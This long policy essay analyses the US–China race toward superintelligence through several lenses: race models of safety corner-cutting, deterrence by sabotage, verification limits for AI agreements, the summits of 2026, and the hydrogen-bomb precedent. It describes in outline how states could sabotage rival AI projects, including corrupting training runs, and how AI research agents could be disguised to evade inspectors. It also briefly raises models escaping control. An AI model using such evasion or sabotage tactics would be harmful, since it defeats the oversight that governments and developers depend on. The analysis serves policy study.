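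A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Someone who thinks a Chinese win would be half as good as an American one, on the scale of the earlier break-even calculation, has an enmity of 0.5.

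Suppose the American team has a capability of 0.8 and the Chinese team 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. To win, the Chinese team must set its safety level more than 0.3 below the American level. If the American level is 0.6, the Chinese team could win with a level just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the American team win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. The Chinese team therefore gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win, but it would gain if the American level were any higher than 0.6.

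So the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% risk of disaster. If enmity were 1, the same lead would give a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% risk. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but the lead shrank to 0.1, the risk would be 80%. A team with no rival would take every precaution and run no risk, so all the danger in this model comes from the race.

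If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, where s is the team's safety level. But the team would have won anyway in one case in n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

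| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to cut corners on safety. But extra teams can reduce the risk when μ is high, so that cutting corners helps little, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

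In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the first column because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The last column fits better now because American and Chinese laboratories can test each other's released models. Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that each side may still misjudge the other.

The model gives mixed support to speeding up. If more chips and better ideas raise American capability, the lead grows and the Americans can take more precautions and still stay ahead. That benefit disappears if China's capability rises by the same amount. Speeding up by dropping precautions is what causes disasters in the model.

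### When a larger catastrophe fails to deter

Investors often gain by putting off a decision they can't undo. A company unsure whether a new technology will work can wait and learn more, and waiting is worth more when the possible mistake is worse. The case for waiting is weaker in a race, because a rival may win in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, won't make rivals wait if it would hit both sides equally.

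Suppose a country can deploy human-level AI at a cost of 1. If the AI is safe, the first country to deploy it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. The AI has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. Deploying first is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1, or −13. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 100, or −20. A rational country therefore deploys first, even though it expects a net loss.

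The expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe appears in both calculations, so it cancels out. Going first is better than going second if the AI is worth more than 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), but deployment brings an expected net gain only if the AI is worth more than 26.25 (21 ÷ 0.8). The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200, the upper limit rises to 51.25 and the lower limit stays at 1.25. A larger loss from a catastrophe therefore widens the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss.

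In the paper's formula for a nuclear strike, by contrast, the prospect of a more destructive war deters countries from striking, because a country that holds back can expect to survive if its rival also holds back. With AI, holding back does not protect a country from a rival's mistake.

The incentive to hurry is stronger still for a country that thinks its own AI is safer. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first avoids a further expected loss of 10. It would deploy even a worthless AI, since its expected loss is 21 if it does and 30 if it lets its rival deploy first. The paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may have the strongest reason to rush. People on both sides may also believe they are the more careful ones.

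All this assumes that the rival will deploy if the first country doesn't. Suppose instead there is some chance that the rival also waits, in which case neither country gains or loses anything. In the original example, waiting is then better if that chance is above 35% (7 ÷ 20). If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, the threshold falls to 17.5%. So a larger catastrophe does deter countries that have some hope of mutual restraint, much as in the stag hunt.

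In the paper's defence, it models a race already under way and assumes by default that a rival will rush, whereas Abraham and colleagues modelled a choice that countries make beforehand. That assumption is reasonable for the last weeks before deployment. It is less convincing for a period in which evidence about Beijing's spending suggests that one side may not be trying to finish first.

The loss from such a race can be large. In the paper's formula, each additional year of safety research removes the same share of the remaining risk. If two years of research bring the chance of success to 80%, four years bring it to 96%, which raises the value of deploying the AI in the example from −13 to 4.6. Sharing the benefits would also remove the incentive to deploy too early in order to be first, but the split would have to be nearly even, with the second country getting about 49% of the AI's value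 in the example.

### The value of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a delay improves safety when three companies compete. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company divides its compute among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Companies that race put half their compute into stronger models and 5% into safety, and they take 18 months to get from the first kind of AI to the second.

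In this model, danger comes from each month that a capable AI system is in use and from each step to a stronger system. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it at the 5% level cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slower company has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

The "value of a month" is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, H. H is the sum of the monthly risks, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. The value of a month at that pace is 8.3%, so another month of delay would take about 0.083 off H and lower the probability of catastrophe to about 73%.

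Companies acting together would accept a month's delay if it was worth more than 0.25%, which is what they lose by receiving their profits a month later. A racing company requires 8.3%, or 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, because the other two companies would also suffer from a catastrophe, and this raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%. The remaining 7.5 percentage points come from competition for customers, since arriving a month earlier improves a company's chance of becoming the market leader.

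| Case | Compute for stronger models | Length of the passage | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the second row nearly stops research on stronger models, though capability still rises because compute doubles every six months. If the rule also made every company use 25% of its compute for safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Without a speed limit, the same safety requirement would lower the risk only to about 54%, because the companies would put all the compute they could into racing. For the same reason, Gan expects that the September 2026 accord, which sets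 no speed limit, will not slow the race.

One company slowing down alone would also achieve much less than a common rule. If one of the three slowed to the common rule's pace, its competitors would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. Publishing every discovery immediately would slow all three to that pace, because none could get ahead. But the model leaves out Chinese laboratories, which could also read the discoveries.

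These results depend heavily on the starting risk of 75%, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the value of a month at full speed is 1.7%. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these weren't for a race at full speed.

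Gan also assumed that three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the climb in capability. Racing companies take about 18 months to complete the climb but get through that second half in about three, so most of the hazard falls in those last three months. Gan assumed the racing pace as well, by setting the strength of the competition for customers so that companies would choose to spend half their compute on stronger models. The model therefore shows how strong companies' incentives must be if they race this hard, but not whether they will.

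A month of delay can even have negative value. If safety research achieved nothing, going slower would only add months of exposure to risk, and even companies acting together would go as fast as they could. Someone who expects safety researchers to learn little from a delay therefore has a coherent case for speed that doesn't depend on competition with China.

### Adding a rival country

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), extends the model to two countries, one with a six-month lead. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through spillover, which closes about a tenth of the gap in capability each month, so spillover shrinks as the gap narrows. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice the six-month lead.

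Those figures imply that, at the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. This share follows from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. A follower that relied on its own research would close the same gap in six months. The model thus quantifies tilmanr and Schaeffer's point that Chinese laboratories would gain less from the United States if American progress slowed.

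The table shows the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. In the first column of figures, the danger ends when one country completes the passage, and in the second, it ends when both have.

| Policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

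Safety research continues during all these pauses. The leader gets most of the benefit of a 12-month pause even if the follower doesn't join, since pausing alone gives 29% and a joint pause gives 27%. But the good results are all in the first column, where the winner can neutralise the loser's dangerous AI. Without that power, a careful leader mostly delays a catastrophe that the follower then causes.

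Supporters of speed can also find some evidence here, because certain safety rules increase the risk of catastrophe when only the leader follows them. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule limiting researchers to older models in their work raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the passage, so the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. If the leader instead shows steady restraint, putting 5% of its compute into stronger models and 25% into safety throughout, the probability falls to 41%. The leader must also keep at least about 0.85% of its compute on stronger models, or the follower will overtake it.

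Delaying the follower also reduces the risk. Halving the spillover lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader uses the extra time to extend its pause, the probability of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter instead lowers it to 24%. Gan doesn't model what such measures would cost or whether they would work.

A joint pause becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Both countries keep installing chips, so a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up faster after a longer pause. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so both countries would need to pay for closer monitoring.

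In Gan's example, that cost exceeds what the countries gain from the pause after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to one. These figures come from made-up values for what each government wants. The finding that warning time shrinks is more reliable, since it requires only that compute keeps growing while capability stays the same.

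### Keeping pace with safety

Companies might also slow down without a common rule if each believes the other will respond in kind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed. There is no risk as long as the leading company stays at or below the threshold, but above it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

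The outcome depends on how dangerous it is above the line. If the danger is low, the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. If it is high, endless racing isn't stable, because a company would sometimes gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. If the danger is in between, either a safe pace or endless racing can last, as in a stag hunt.

The boundaries between these cases depend on four quantities. Relative to a full speed of 1, the line rises at speed g. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Pacing can last if the hazard rate is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing can last if it is at most (1 − g)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, with g at 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster progress in safety therefore makes companies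 willing to slow down at much lower hazard rates.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to keep to the safe pace.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can develop a model for some time before its rival sees it can build a lead that the rival's later response won't erase. In the middle range of danger, pacing can last only if the delay before the rival sees the model stays short enough. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models would shorten that delay.

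In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had studied a harsher version in July, in which a company that stops can never start again. They found that companies always stop at some point if each knows the other is rational and sees immediately when the other stops. If companies learn this slowly enough, they may race until disaster is certain. The same happens whenever each company thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic that will never stop.

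Better monitoring doesn't always help at moderate levels of trust. A company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to let the rival stop first, and if both wait, neither stops early. If monitoring gets even faster, this problem disappears, because a company then gains almost nothing by waiting.

Root's models give a more pessimistic picture of how rivalry between governments develops. In them, repeated encounters make competition worse, even though repetition often helps rivals cooperate because each can punish the other later. The prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AI breakthrough and the option of striking first also make competition worse. Only the build-up of shared dangers eases it.

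### Clear leads and close races

The models reach different conclusions about a clear lead mainly because they assume different reasons for the leader to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader cuts corners only because a close rival might overtake it, so a bigger lead always means more safety when everyone's capability is known. Gan's two-country model gives mostly the same result. In that model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating on a joint pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

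In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the leader's payoff grows with its lead, and slowing down lets the rival catch up. A leader therefore has more to lose by slowing down when its lead is large. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, a leader exactly on the safety line does best to stay on it as it moves if the lead is 0.1. If the lead is 0.3, racing forever gives a slightly higher payoff than settling into a safe pace at once. The leader also keeps racing if capability is already far beyond the safety line, because safety would take too long to catch up.

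So a government with a clear lead can be cautious with less risk of being overtaken, but it may not want to be. Which effect is stronger depends on what the leader values. A government that wants a lead mainly for protection behaves more like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while one that benefits from every additional month of superiority behaves more like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's. President Trump's refusal to slow down while far ahead sounds more like the second.

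A lopsided rivalry can also make an agreement less stable. In Gan's example, each country expects half the control over the outcome if both race. If the leader expected 60%, the follower would gain less from a pause and be more tempted to cheat, so the pause would hold for about three months instead of 19.

The models also differ on whether information makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models usually need to see each other to slow down. Armstrong's teams each set their safety level once, so news about a rival can only tempt them to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see by rewarding restraint and punishing haste. If Washington and Beijing can respond to each other over months, openness about unreleased AI models is more likely to help.

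### What nobody has measured

A supporter of speed could fairly object that the race models overstate the benefit of delay. In all of them, safety improves with time or effort, but more capable AI doesn't help improve it. Gan's equations allow for such help, but the calculations leave it out. If safety researchers need very capable AI to make progress, as *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges they may, an early delay improves safety only a little and a later one improves it much more.

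Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that outside risk assessments, with a government cap on risk, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. If safety research were a quarter less productive than Gan inferred, racing companies would put 95% of their compute into stronger models and face an 89% risk. Both of Gan's papers use the same scenario, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

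The gain from cutting corners is just as uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues represent it with μ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full information, doubling μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 shows how much time one company lost to one precaution. It doesn't show how many months, if any, a laboratory would gain by abandoning its safety work. There might be no gain, since a model that ignores instructions is also a worse product.

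## Restraint by threat of attack and restraint by agreement

The last premise in the case for speed is that nothing can reliably restrain both countries. The threat of attack might restrain them if each government expected its rival to wreck any attempt to build superintelligence, and an agreement might if each could check that the other was complying. Both depend on how each government interprets the other's behaviour.

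### How an American sprint would look from Beijing

Two states can arm against each other even if neither wants a war, because each has to guess what the other's weapons are for. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress can't invade anyone, so it gives its neighbours little cause for alarm. Rivals have more reason to worry about frontier AI, because the same model can find software flaws to repair or to exploit and, as Kreps points out, the progress that matters is hidden in code, data and private computers.

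If Congress funded the "Manhattan Project-like program" that its commission proposed, Beijing would see the budget, the chip orders and the new power stations. But it could not tell whether the Americans meant to disarm China or only to keep China from reaching human-level AI first. Chinese planners would have to prepare for the worse possibility.

China's leaders could try to match the sprint. A shortage of chips would limit them at first, but the sprint might help create the rival it was meant to beat by alarming them into pooling the country's chips in one project, which they have had little reason to do so far.

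China could also move against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and adds nine a year, while China has one and adds one a year from its own factories. After two years the United States would still lead nine to one (27 to 3). If a blockade stopped all new American supply at the start, the lead would be three to one (9 to 3). Export controls have given Beijing less to lose from this option, since China already can't buy TSMC's best chips legally. But moving against Taiwan would still risk war with the United States and the loss of much of China's trade, so fear of an AI project is unlikely to be enough on its own to make Beijing do it.

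The United States and China could also negotiate. In 1979 NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe and at the same time offered Moscow talks on limiting them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but in 1987 it agreed with the United States to scrap that whole class of missiles. A build-up can therefore lead to a deal. This deal, however, took eight years and a change of Soviet leader, and eight years is a long time if AI is improving every few months.

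### Deterrence by sabotage

The remaining response is sabotage, which *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the basis of a system of deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds, so a state that expects sabotage has no reason to make the bid.

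The attacks they describe become steadily more violent. Spies first watch the project, then hackers or bribed employees quietly spoil its training runs. If that fails, the rival openly attacks the cooling systems or power stations that the data centres need. It might then bomb the data centres, though the three authors think this would probably be unnecessary. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore use force. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, tell critics that no superpower would stay passive while its rival made a lead in AI permanent.

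Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear beforehand how they would escalate, so that the threats don't start a war by accident. They also want data centres built far from cities, and inspections that use AI to check a project without exposing its secrets. They have little faith in an unverified moratorium, because armed forces want many of the dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

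If this kind of deterrence worked, the United States would gain nothing by racing to build superintelligence, because China would stop the project before it succeeded. But sabotage would probably fail if it came after the rival had finished its superintelligence, whereas a submarine crew can retaliate at any point after a nuclear attack.

### Whether the threat would work

A government has to detect an AI project before it can stop it. Satellites can find large data centres, and AI companies disclose a lot themselves. OpenAI, for example, has published its target date for an automated AI researcher. It is harder to tell when a company has reached such a goal, because the decisive work could happen in existing data centres, on chips that had recently been serving customers.

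False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for superintelligence, and spies flag 90% of the real bids but also about 10% of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids (4.5 of every 14), so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary company.

An attack also has to reach the project. Data centres are vulnerable, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But a large project can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere. If a project used ten equal data centres and an attacker disabled eight, it would still run at about 45% of its former pace, by Parrack's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Work that would have taken eight months would take 18. That delay would be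 valuable, but the attacker would have to destroy most of a rival's AI industry to get it.

Covert attacks may achieve less. Around 2009, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, roughly a tenth of the total. Iran replaced them within months.

Timing is difficult for the same reason. An attack that comes too early looks unprovoked and gives the victim years to rebuild, perhaps in secret. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and better-hidden nuclear programme. An attack that comes too late leaves a finished model intact. In the scenario behind Gan's calculations, the most dangerous period lasts only about three months, and a rival would have to notice, decide and strike within it.

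Attacking data centres also risks escalation. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on American soil, and few presidents would leave it unanswered. A cyberattack is easier to deny, but denial undermines deterrence, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. If a government proves that it can disable a rival's network, it also helps the rival fix the weakness. Sabotage could also make the technology more dangerous, because secretly corrupting a model's training may cause it to fail in ways its developers don't expect.

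In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three groups: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and reassuring the potential attacker. A government that expected sabotage would probably start by hardening and hiding its data centres, a sensible precaution that removes the vulnerability on which restraint by threat of attack depends.

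Covert sabotage is the most believable threat, and it would probably delay a rival's AI development by weeks or months. Missile strikes might delay it longer, but a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to doubt that anyone would order them.

### Preparing to stop a Chinese project

In August 2026, CNAS recommended that American officials rehearse when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also recommended developing a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, without which officials couldn't know when to act. It called for diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI as well. CNAS expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and advises policymakers to manage that tension instead of choosing one over the other.

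An exercise does not commit anyone to an attack, and it might discourage one by showing officials how little they would know. Beijing could still see the exercise as preparation for one, much as Americans would if a Chinese institute proposed the same exercise about the United States.

Attacking a project that may become a threat in a few years would be preventive war, which most international lawyers regard as illegal, rather than pre-emption, which is an attack on an enemy who is about to strike. Preventive war can tempt even a government that would prefer to bargain. Suppose two countries divide 100 points of influence and China has 40. A war that stopped the American project would leave China with 25. If Chinese leaders expect American superintelligence to leave them with 10, they do better by fighting. Both countries would prefer a peaceful deal that left China with 30, but once the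 United States had superintelligence, nothing would force it to keep the deal.

An agreement would have to solve that problem as well as slow the race. It could do so by giving China something lasting before the balance shifts, such as inspectors inside American projects or its own access to the technology. Most Americans who favour speed would find either very hard to accept.

### The case for a faster and more open race

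Kreps argues that a long, uncertain wait for AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, so moving faster need not increase the danger. She cites the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On her account, a faster transition to AGI would leave less time for such mistakes.

She also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use it to simulate a crisis, such as how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics or where sanctions might lead. If rivals built separate systems but shared some methods for testing them, their leaders might at least expect similar consequences from the same move. She doesn't think this requires a United Nations AGI or requires anyone to publish their code.

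Kreps's argument depends on governments and companies being able to follow one another's progress through published tests, computing power and similar signs. She admits that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that Beijing might prefer secrecy. She answers that openness can grow in small, checkable steps, because even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic misunderstanding. That is reasonable, but a sprint for decisive advantage would discourage even small steps.

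To reduce the total risk of war, speeding up AI also has to shorten the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. If the risk of a major war is 2% a year and the dangerous period lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 33%. Halving the period cuts it to 18%. But if the faster race also doubles the yearly risk to 4%, the total over ten years is about 34%, roughly what it was without the speedup. Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period to shorten.

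She considers the objection that governments might rely too much on systems that make mistakes. She replies that errors are becoming rarer and that armed forces that start testing early can agree on what to do when one occurs. It is less clear that AGI could predict a crisis between nuclear powers, because there is hardly any data to learn from, as Scharre's example of the Soviet VRYAN system suggests.

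Knowing more about a rival can be destabilising too. A government that would wait while unsure whether it is falling behind may act if it learns it will lose its deterrent next year. The nuclear example also fits her argument poorly. Both superpowers had tested powerful hydrogen bombs by the end of 1955, so it was no longer uncertain whether such weapons would arrive, yet the worst crises over Berlin and Cuba came several years later.

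### What inspectors would have to check

Instead of guessing, the two sides could make an agreement that each can verify. The table lists the three things that a limit on frontier AI would most need to cover.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors could check | What a country could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory output, sales, data centres, electricity use | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
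| Large training runs | Chip records, repeated samples of the work | Training split among sites or disguised as customer service |
| Research done by AI | Staff interviews, records of what the models are doing | Research agents that look like ordinary programming agents |

Chips are the easiest to count. Few factories can make the best ones, and a data centre with 100,000 of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Kreps suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and watching patterns of energy use, all of which need less access than a full inspection. Some chips would go uncounted. Smugglers apparently moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia, which would be about 75,000 chips at $40,000 each. That is a large hidden stock, but frontier developers use several times as many.

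Training is harder to check because it has become less distinct from running a model. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results. Most of the computing goes into those attempts, during which the model runs as it does for customers.

A limit on recursive self-improvement would have to cover research by AI, which is the hardest activity to inspect. An inspector would have to look at the work itself to tell whether an agent is designing a better model or writing software for a bank, and would therefore see trade secrets and customers' private data. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope AI inspectors could do this without leaking what they see, but each country would first have to trust a machine that somebody else might have tampered with.

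Better training methods also weaken any limit on compute. Suppose a country hides 5% of the chips that a frontier project uses today, and research makes training three times as efficient each year. In about two years and nine months, the hidden chips could do what the whole project can do today. The limit would have to get stricter every year to give the same protection.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so alike and so mixed together that checking one means exposing the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable through measures such as watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. This could ease the security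 dilemma by making weapons easier to identify, but it wouldn't slow a race to superintelligence, since a civilian model can escape control as easily as a military one.

An agreement is still possible. In a stag hunt, verification only has to make each side confident enough in the other's compliance that restraint becomes the better choice, and catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Early detection is easier for a limit on new data centres than for a ban on certain kinds of research.

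### The promises of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side at a September meeting. By then, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Bessent answered on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

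The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September meeting, argued that talks could test that assumption. The research institute reasoned that the Communist Party fears anything that threatens its rule, and may see a reckless American laboratory as a greater danger than its own laboratories. It wanted an emergency line for AI incidents, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a joint declaration by the two presidents, and open publication of research on keeping AI under control.

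China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had set two conditions: that the two sides separate real security threats from mere technological competition, and that the United States show that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thought Washington had largely met the second. The administration had kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, while its confidential licensing arrangement exempted Chinese open-weight models. But those measures restrict a model's release, and a company can keep building a stronger one while it waits.

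Washington's proposals were modest, reportedly to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks by AI and to let laboratories in both countries "police themselves". On 24 September, as Xi arrived at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

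The summit did produce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A channel is useful only if both sides answer it, and China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

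The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed three days after the announcement and binds neither government. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted four layers of controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The White House was considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Even binding audits would leave each company free to choose its pace, although an auditor who could see unreleased models might one day help verify a limit.

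On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that they also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions made with AI, but that neither side has explained how this would work. That second agreement broadens a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

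| Date | Step | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing summit | Officials will set up a channel for talks |
| 26 September | Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two governments will meet by November |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six American companies will accept controls and audits, voluntarily |
| 19 November | Shenzhen summit | Both governments will set minimum guardrails and keep humans involved in major military decisions |

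No step in the table slows anyone down or lets one country inspect the other. The new American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, and Euronews reported the two leaders' disagreement under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Still, the two governments had no channel on the subject in April, and by November they had agreed that some guardrails should exist. The claim that no restraint is available is therefore a prediction about talks that have barely begun.

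### The hydrogen bomb

Washington faced a similar choice after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed this. Six of the eight advisers present wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because it might become a means of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to make the same pledge and basing the American decision on their response. The advisers still favoured making more atomic bombs and studying how a little fusion fuel could strengthen them.

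President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950 and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. He made it an urgent programme in March, after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, confessed to spying for Moscow.

Soviet physicists were studying the hydrogen bomb by 1946, and in 1948 a group that included Andrei Sakharov began serious work on a design. The Soviet government approved a full programme less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing suggests that the American decision may have sped up a project that was already well under way.

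The United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much weaker design in August 1953 and an equivalent one in November 1955. The American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts, and the United States didn't use it to force the Soviet Union to stop its program.

The United States didn't use the threat of attack either. In 1950 it had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had about five. NSC 68, a strategy paper US officials wrote that April, rejected preventive war despite that advantage. This counts against the idea that threats of open attack would restrain an AI project today, when both the United States and China can retaliate. Covert sabotage would be cheaper and easier to attempt than anything available in 1950.

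Restraint by agreement was never tried, because nobody made the offer that Fermi and Rabi proposed. Violations of such an agreement would have been much easier to detect than violations of an AI agreement. A full-scale nuclear test throws radioactive debris into the air, and American aircraft had detected the 1949 Soviet test by collecting it. A laboratory can finish a superintelligent model without leaving any such trace.

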